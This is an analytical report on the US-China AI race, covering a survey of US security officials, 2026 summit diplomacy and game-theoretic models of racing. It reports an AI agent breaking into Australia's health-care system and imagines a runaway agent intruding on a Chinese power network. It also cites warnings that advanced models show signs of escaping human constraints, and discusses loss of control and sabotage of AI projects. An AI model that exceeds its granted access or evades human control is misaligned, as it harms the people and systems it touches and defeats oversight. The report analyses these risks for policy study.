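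Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published online in June 2024, became one of the best-known arguments for the national framing. Its three principles are that the United States should treat superintelligence as a national security question, stay ahead of every other country, and avoid mishandling the technology. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an existential race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal an advanced model just before AI begins to improve itself very rapidly.

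Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to the problem of controlling systems smarter than people, and he argues that a comfortable American lead would leave time to solve it. On this view, the country must win the prize before it can deal with the threat. But the plan works only if the United States is willing to slow down once it is ahead, which may be hard for a government that has spent years describing any loss of its lead as a mortal danger.

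Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm that specialises in AI, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, so he may profit from the race he recommends. The U.S.-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI about five months after his essay appeared. He had predicted a government project of this kind, and his readers in Washington had the power to start one, though this does not prove that the commission's members took the idea from him.

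### How national security professionals weigh the danger

People who work in national security are an important audience for both framings, and their jobs should incline them towards the national one. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the results in September. Among the respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, many of them at the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House.

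One question asked respondents how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, would accept less than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Another 26 per cent would accept a chance of 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent of all respondents who would accept 20 per cent or more. About a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

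The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than ten million people before 2050. About 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both this question and the one about acceptable risk, and 45 per cent of them put the actual risk in a higher range than they thought acceptable.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61 per cent judged the risk to be at or above their own limit. This higher figure includes the 16 per cent whose two answers fell in the same range. Since each range covers many values, some of these people may have thought the risk slightly below their limit. The lower figure, which excludes them, is safer to use and represents about 25 people.

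When asked about speed and safety more generally, 38 per cent of respondents chose a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Only 2 per cent strongly preferred speed, compared with 12 per cent who strongly preferred safety. These views differ greatly from the Pentagon's position that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

Seventy-two per cent of respondents placed adversaries' misuse of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats, more than chose any other threat. Thirty-nine per cent chose the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI. Yet 61 per cent wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. People can evidently fear an adversary and still support restraint, at least where the restraint would also bind the adversary.

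Agreements had support, but respondents showed little confidence in them. They rated international coordination last among ways to reduce catastrophic risk, well behind testing models and building technical safeguards. They may have preferred domestic safeguards partly because a government can adopt them without relying on anyone else, however serious it thinks the danger is.

The sample probably makes the profession look more cautious than it is. The institute found respondents through its own contacts and their suggestions, and 111 of the 350 people it invited completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. All the respondents were American, so the results cannot show whether Chinese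 officials would make the same trade-off.

Even so, the survey suggests that some people who think about AI as a matter of national power also recognise the danger. Many respondents saw its strategic value, with 78 per cent naming cyber defence among the areas that would benefit most from AI and 73 per cent naming intelligence analysis. Institutional incentives may hinder restraint more than individual opinions do. A procurement officer who delays a useful system has to explain the delay this year, whereas the risk of a catastrophe is spread over decades and shared by everyone.

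### Safeguards that serve the nation

A national framing can also lead a government to adopt safeguards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of protecting a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. If the American government made its leading companies guard their weights better to keep China from stealing them, its purpose would be purely competitive. But terrorists and criminals would also find the weights harder to steal, and dangerous abilities would spread more slowly.

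The case is stronger for limiting what models tell users about making pathogens, because a state loses little military strength by doing so. It can also require firms that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. The White House's July 2025 AI plan included DNA screening and tests of advanced models for national security risks, alongside its measures for winning the AI race. Governments may also share an interest in such safeguards, since no state wants private groups to acquire weapons that it cannot control.

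Protecting weights has a less certain effect on the danger from AI itself. A company that fears theft less may feel able to build a more powerful system sooner, and a government that has secured its lead may see less need to talk to its rival. National competition can also lead a government to favor releasing weights. The same White House plan encouraged American companies to release models whose weights anyone can download, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American technology. Whether weights are protected or released then depends on which policy seems to bring more influence.

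*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race is already making military AI less safe. It compares this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr argued that a technology's safety limits should reflect the risks society accepts in daily life. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target far below it. Engineers could estimate the risk, but elected representatives and regulators had to decide how much was acceptable.

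Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations now make that decision themselves, and justify looser standards by the need to stay ahead of China. Unreliable systems could cause deadly mistakes in war and give an adversary new weaknesses to exploit. Lower military standards could also spread to civilian systems such as power grids. If so, the national framing damages the security it is meant to protect.

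Khlaaf and Myers West also blame talk of extinction, which they consider speculative. They argue that it helps technologists replace established engineering tests with vague claims about safety. This is a useful warning that more attention to humanity's survival does not necessarily lead to more careful engineering. But rules against theft or against help with bioweapons do not depend on the more dramatic claims of either framing, and engineers can apply ordinary tests to many of them.

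A national framing most easily supports safeguards that keep dangerous abilities away from other people. Limits on what the country itself builds or uses are harder to justify this way, unless the forbidden use offers no advantage. In 2026, lawmakers considered limits both on uses that offer an advantage and on uses that don't. Early in the year, the Pentagon's contract talks with Anthropic broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and members of Congress introduced several bills to restrict such uses. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the institute's survey, 96 per cent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, where faster analysis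 might give the United States an advantage.

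## The United States and China on AI in 2026

Only an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could limit how both countries' forces use AI, because Congress can restrict only American forces. In 2026 the two governments began to discuss AI regularly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and talked about AI each time. Between meetings, each government kept trying to get ahead of the other in AI.

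The two governments published very few sentences about AI after the meetings, and these often differed. A sentence that both published is good evidence of an agreement. An announcement by one government may describe only what that government wanted, and a remark to a reporter is not binding.

### Beijing, May

Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's account of the meeting mentioned the growing contest over technology.

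The only official news about AI came from China. Answering a question at a press briefing on 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not name any particular danger.

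In July, Reuters reported that American and Chinese officials would meet in September to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), these would be the first such talks under Trump's administration. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai. Commentators could therefore treat even an invitation to discuss a common danger as evidence of who was ahead.

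### Washington, September

Fear of AI had grown in the United States by the time Xi arrived. On 23 September, the day before the summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council. *AI arms race takes centre stage* (Ghobrial, 2026) reports that Altman called even a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable. Amodei described the unchecked pace of AI development as the most important security issue in the world.

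Trump posted the next morning that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. But in his opening remarks, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The White House published its list of results from Xi's visit late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI, according to which the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would create a channel for communicating about incidents. China published its own list the following day, and it includes the same dialogue and channel, as Global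 Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) shows. These are the firmest results of the year's AI diplomacy.

The lists use different terms for AI. According to the White House, the presidents agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the new term for AI of every kind, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

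China's release also records that the two countries' militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but does not link this to AI.

If an American company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. With a quick call over the incident channel, they could learn that it was an accident and get help stopping it. Such accidents do happen. That same week, according to Ghobrial, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into his country's health-care system.

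The caller in this example would have to admit that a leading American company had lost control of its system, and the details might show a rival what the system could do. The prize therefore gives each side a reason to say as little as possible, even on a call like this. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for a call, or what each government would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow continued to build missiles after they set up that link in 1963, following the Cuban missile crisis.

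### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's written account of the meeting, reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's proposal, not an agreement, and attributes no remarks about AI to Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

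The next day, American officials described a more ambitious result to reporters. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

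In the same interview, Bessent gave a narrower version, in which no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If a general approved an air campaign and software then chose and struck targets for days afterward, the narrower version might allow it because a person launched the operation. The wider version would require a person to take part in each decision.

China's account mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in writing that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons, but so far it is known only from what one side told the press.

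### Trump's reasons for resisting limits

Trump has given several reasons for not regulating AI, and only some of them concern China. He most often cites the AI race. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He also thinks that rules slow invention, which would be a reason to avoid them even if no other country were working on AI.

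Another reason is that he considers existing law sufficient. On the morning of the September summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can punish a company after its product has hurt people, and the threat of prosecution may make other companies more careful, but it would be of little use after an accident that killed most of the public.

ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Like his dismissal of climate change, this makes his behaviour weaker evidence for the prize argument. But his doubts may not be fixed, since he has said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

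### China's warnings about control and survival

Xi's phrase "human control" could mean that a person approves military decisions, that the state supervises its AI companies, or that engineers can stop a system that acts against human interests. Chinese officials have been more precise elsewhere. In September, China issued the third version of its AI safety framework. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, points out in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that this version names loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use.

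The bluntest warning appeared on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, discusses fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that select targets by algorithm, but it calls the possible loss of human control over AI "more alarming". It says the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It warns that in an intelligence explosion, which usually means a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop unintended goals that could even threaten human survival.

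Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that no Chinese outlet of such authority has used stronger language about existential risk. Jacquesthibs reports this judgement with the cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

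*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which *Qiushi*'s website carried on 27 November, repeats the warning about human survival almost word for word. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the warning was probably not meant only to impress foreigners. None of this shows what the government intends to do.

The essay recommends faster research on safety tools, more help for poorer countries and a larger role for the United Nations, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. It also accuses "certain countries" of treating AI too much as a security matter, breaking up the industry's supply chains with repeated export controls, and so destroying the trust that cooperation on military AI would need. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the writer names humanity as the thing in danger and objects when other governments name the nation. Securitization is supposed to justify extraordinary measures, but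 the essay proposes ordinary ones.

These warnings also suit China. American controls on chips are among the biggest obstacles its AI companies face, and they would be harder to defend if countries treated AI safety as a common project. Hobson and Corry's suspicion of those who speak for humanity applies as much to a country that is behind in AI as to one that is ahead. The warnings may still be sincere, since a government can believe a danger is real and also use it to advance its interests.

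### Chips, rare earths and armies

On the same Monday that *Qiushi* published its essay, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips. The new steps cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Without them, a company that cannot import an advanced chip can pay to use the same chip in a third country, train its model there and bring the model home as a file. According to AsiaOne, the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was still the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia.

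Bessent defended these limits in the interview in which he announced the understanding on military decisions. He is in charge of talking to China about AI's dangers and led the work on the incident channel in September, and he regards staying ahead of China as the main protection against those dangers. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

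China also restricts exports, though of different goods. It produces most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, chips and weapons. In May the White House said China would address American complaints about shortages of several of these metals and about limits on selling the equipment to process them. In September the two governments were still working on these issues.

The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理* that every major country sees AI as the key to commanding the high ground of future development. As evidence from the United States, Zhou cites Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on computing, and a proposal, backed by Bessent, that leading AI companies give about 5 per cent of their shares to a government-designated body. Zhou also lists new Chinese models that have nearly caught up with the American ones. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI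 released Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking.

Zhou also cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in their operations against Iran. Even the wider version of Bessent's rule would permit this if an officer approved each target, so the United States may not have promised to change anything it does. The Chinese armed forces have spent years preparing for "intelligentized" warfare and displayed many uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The *Qiushi* essay criticizes armies everywhere for deploying autonomous weapons faster, but does not mention China's own weapons.

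### One race or two

Some observers think that American companies are trying to build the most capable AI possible, perhaps superintelligence, while China's leaders mainly want to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70 per cent of their potential market by 2027. A second follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), likewise urges governments to leave room for AI to strengthen the "real economy".

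If this is right, what China wants from AI may be largely separable from the worst hazard. A factory, for example, does not need superintelligence to spot faulty parts. China could then accept a ban on the most dangerous systems and still get most of what it wants. The United States would be the one making most of the sacrifice, so an American president might well regard such a ban as a trick.

The division is much less neat in practice. Moonshot's model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than a task like inspecting car doors requires. Jacquesthibs describes Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, another Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist of the internet company Tencent calls self-improvement a very plain idea. Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take seriously the prospect of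 AI that matches people, but not yet of AI that far exceeds them. Americans also care about spreading AI, which is partly why the White House wants companies to release models openly.

China's emphasis on everyday uses of AI may also reflect a shortage of chips. A country without enough computing power to lead has good reason to praise a different kind of success, and might change its mind if it caught up. Chip purchases cannot show whether China aims to lead or to spread everyday use, because both require many chips. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, which suggests they want independence from American suppliers but is consistent with either goal.

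Chinese companies and the Party also want different things from AI. Engineers at Zhipu may hope for self-improving AI while officials care more about growth and jobs, just as Altman and Trump hold different views of the danger. The armed forces of both countries, however, want much the same thing from AI. Even if the two governments had different aims, each would still have to consider what the other might do with a far more powerful system.

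### Thin agreements

The prize argument gives a simple explanation of the year's events. Both governments said that AI could be dangerous, or at least needed guardrails, and then agreed only to measures that did not hinder their efforts to lead. Neither promised to build less, to test its models before release or to let the other check anything. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes bold joint action very difficult. Bessent said much the same, without meaning to criticise, when he explained that the rule on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

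The trade talks at the same summits are a useful comparison. The two leaders distrusted each other just as much there, yet they supported lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The goods had to be "non-sensitive", so officials chose ones that offered no strategic advantage. But a tariff cut also brings money to both countries soon, whereas a limit on AI would only lower the risk of something that may never happen. Governments might prefer the tariff cut even if they were not rivals.

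Trump's disbelief in the danger is another possible explanation, and it may be enough for the United States. Disbelief explains China's behavior less well. The Party's journal warned that AI might threaten human survival, yet the government has not proposed that anyone slow down, and Chinese companies keep releasing stronger models. A state that acknowledges the danger and continues anyway is better evidence for the prize argument than one whose leader dismisses the danger. But one essay in a Party journal does not show that Xi is worried, and a country that thinks it is behind may expect the country ahead to slow down first. Miailhe, who wants the two countries to agree on red lines, says that if either refuses to be bound, others will have little reason to hold back alone.

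The events of 2026 can also count against the argument because, as with Biden's 2023 order, a bigger prize did not simply make leaders ignore the hazard. AI became far more capable between May and November. Over the same period, however, the White House went from a fact sheet that did not mention AI to a written agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, and Trump went from rejecting guardrails in September to announcing joint ones in November. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting left the technology contest unresolved, but the two governments started talking while it continued.

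Visible accidents probably had much to do with this. A runaway agent is frightening no matter who built it, and by September company leaders were warning about their own products. ABC News reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown that month and pointed out that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Alarm about the hazard can therefore rise along with the value of the prize, and the fifth step of the argument is too simple if it means that one displaces the other.

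The talks are weaker evidence against the claim that a prize obstructs restraint. Rivals often talk while they race, and the negotiators of 1946 met for months without stopping either bomb programme. The follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. That may be good diplomacy, but such agreements would not show whether either country would give up an advantage in AI. A better test would be an incident report that embarrassed the country sending it, or a limit on training that both governments could check.

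## Whether winning the AI race would be worth anything

The American and Chinese governments keep competing over AI partly because each expects to gain from being ahead. But an AI system that nobody can control is no use to the country that built it. If the first country to build superintelligence lost control of it and everybody died, winning would have been a disaster for that country too. A government that was certain of that outcome would have no reason to race, whatever its rival did.

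Leaders deciding whether to race for AI have to weigh an advantage they might gain against a catastrophe that might not happen, without knowing what their rival will do. Because of this uncertainty, even a leader who thinks catastrophe would be far worse than defeat can have a reason to race.

### A worked example

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. A state that builds it first and keeps control gains 10, while its rival loses 6 because it now faces a much stronger state. If either state loses control of its superintelligence, both lose 100. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

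If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is p. If only one races, it can spend more time on safety, so the chance of catastrophe falls to p/2.

- When both race, a safe outcome is worth 2 to each on average (halfway between +10 and −6). Each can therefore expect (1 − p) × 2 − 100p, which is 2 − 102p.
- A state that races alone can expect (1 − p/2) × 10 − 50p, which is 10 − 55p.
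- A state that holds back while its rival races can expect (1 − p/2) × (−6) − 50p, which is −6 − 47p.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 9.45 | −6.47 | 0 |
| 5% | −3.10 | 7.25 | −8.35 | 0 |
| 16% | −14.32 | 1.20 | −13.52 | 0 |
| 20% | −18.40 | −1.00 | −15.40 | 0 |

Once p exceeds about 2 per cent, both states would be better off if both held back than if both raced. But until p reaches about 14.5 per cent, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. At 5 per cent, for example, a state that races gets 7.25 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −3.10 instead of −8.35 if its rival races. Between these thresholds, both states therefore race and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines as a game in which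 defecting is always the better move even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Between about 14.5 and 18 per cent, each state wants to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Above about 18 per cent, a state does better by holding back even if its rival is racing.

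Now suppose that winning and losing are both worth nothing, so that only the catastrophe counts. A state that races alone can expect −50p, and if both race, each can expect −100p. Racing makes a state worse off whatever its rival does, at any level of risk above zero, so in this example only the prize gives a state a reason to accept the danger.

This arithmetic shows that the prize argument is coherent, though not how real leaders behave. Two states can both know that a race is bad for them and still race, and a bigger gap between winning and losing makes them tolerate more risk.

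How bad leaders think a catastrophe would be matters as much as its probability. If a loss of control counted as −1,000 instead of −100, holding back would always be better once the probability of losing control exceeded 2 per cent, rather than 18 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

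### What the published models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams each choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so a weaker team can catch up by skimping on safety, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that competition makes disaster more likely in this model, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can do the same. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to get in front.

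Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption because it excludes what makes AI unusual, the possibility that disaster would be worse than losing. In their model, a "frontrunner" and a "laggard" each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth anything from 0 (the winner takes all) to 1 (winning brings no advantage). The loss from a catastrophe can be any size. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

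For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these results:

- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, both states race.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 9 times as much, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If it costs more than that, each pauses whatever the other does.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 6. If the winner has no advantage, pausing is always best, as in the worked example. Greater uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed also lowers both thresholds. A state that is far ahead may pause for fear of catastrophe while its rival cuts corners to overtake it.

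These results make restraint look easier than it may be, because a pause in this model is a slower, perfectly safe way of competing. One of the two states still gets superintelligence in the end, so neither has to give up the prize for good. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people see a growing danger. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes set up in 2023 and 2024. It shows concern, but none of the governments involved stopped building anything. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

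Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combined an arms race with a patent race, in which nobody knows who will finish first and the winner gains most. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they found that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, and that investing in safety can increase the risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

In the worked example, both states hold back when racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, so there is no catastrophe. If safety research then halves that risk to 10 per cent, racing becomes each state's best choice, and the actual chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10 per cent. Safety research can still be worthwhile, because states that were going to race anyway are much better off with it.

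*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI and that each can choose only normal or accelerated development. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Because one country always builds AGI in this model, it cannot show whether states would agree not to build AGI at all. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate on the way to AGI, which could create conditions for cooperation.

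In all these models, restraint becomes more attractive as the prize shrinks or the feared catastrophe grows. The models differ in how much restraint is asked of a state, and none can establish how large the prize or the risk really is.

### How a country could win and still lose

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both beliefs and argues that they make racing a very bad idea.

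A rival that knew it was about to become defenceless would have a strong reason to interfere. If its spies could steal the work, it would keep pace and the American lead would disappear. If security were too good for that, it might attack the data centres while it still could. In one series of war games about such a race, the states that had fallen behind regularly started fights. Real governments would probably be more careful, because players in a war game do not risk their own cities.

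Even if the country avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the country that built it. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to respond, which would also leave engineers very little time to adapt their methods for controlling it.

Even a well-controlled AI system might ruin the country that owned it. Whichever company, project leader or part of the security services ran the system would have more power than the rest of the state, which would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore lose its own democracy as a result of racing to protect democracy from China.

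This argument is strong against people who expect total dominance, but weaker against a government that only wants better drones, better intelligence and a richer economy than its rival. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that pursuing a general lead in technology, which was what most American policymakers wanted at the time of writing, need not involve a race to superintelligence.

They also argue that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections would not need to be very reliable.

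The worked example can also become a trust dilemma. If the harm from losing were 15 instead of 6, then at a risk of 20 per cent each state would hold back if its rival did but race if its rival raced, because defeat would hurt more than victory would help. Katzke and Futerman assume this when they describe states as wanting to survive, not to dominate. Whether they are right depends on the motives of particular governments, which are as hard to establish now as Stalin's were in 1946.

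A government that cares only about survival might still build superintelligence. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, leading to either Chinese dominance or a loss of control. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, because that carries the lower risk. Katzke and Futerman use this example to answer Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity is logically also a threat to every nation. That is true, but leaders may consider another threat to the nation more likely.

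The choice reverses if human extinction is somewhat more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, and most people would probably say it is far worse than that. An agreement that made China less likely to build would also reverse the choice, and Katzke and Futerman prefer this solution.

### Would a lead last?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the prize is as large as its supporters think. A country with the most advanced AI of some future year might easily defeat one that had only today's, but it would have a much harder time against one whose AI was a few months behind. The leader would therefore need a large lead, and several things tend to shrink it. Followers can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model. They can also steal the model itself. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale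 of computer security, and keeping out a determined government takes level five. Armies also need large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build.

An intelligence explosion might still open a large gap quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would make it more likely that nobody would stay in control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the loser of the race could still deter an attack.

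Even a doubtful prize can give states a reason to race. If the gain from winning and the loss from defeat in the worked example were both halved, racing would still be each state's best choice up to a risk of about 7.6 per cent.

The payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI* have a similar problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the advantage may not materialise, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these figures racing is never worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A cautious government could therefore still decide to race.

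Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's decision to race affects whether its rival races. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and companies gave away many strong models. A country that began to race in earnest might then provoke the competition it feared.

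Rendall and colleagues made the same argument in October 2026. Dung worked on both papers and on the model by Roussel and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from independent groups.

### Sabotage close to the finish

A rival might also disable a leading AI project before anyone could benefit from it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state close to dominance through AI should expect other states to disable its project, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it.

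They describe increasingly serious measures. Spies would start by reading the developers' messages. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply could follow, with missile strikes as a last resort. Putting the data centre underground would be slow and extremely expensive, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

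Such a threat works only if a failed attempt leaves the state worse off than not trying. In the worked example, racing alone is worth 7.25 at a risk of 5 per cent. If a rival had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, and failure returned the state to where it started, an attempt would still be worth 1.45, so the state would try. If failure instead left the state 3 worse off, through wasted money or a dangerous crisis, the attempt would be worth −0.95 and the state would do better to hold back.

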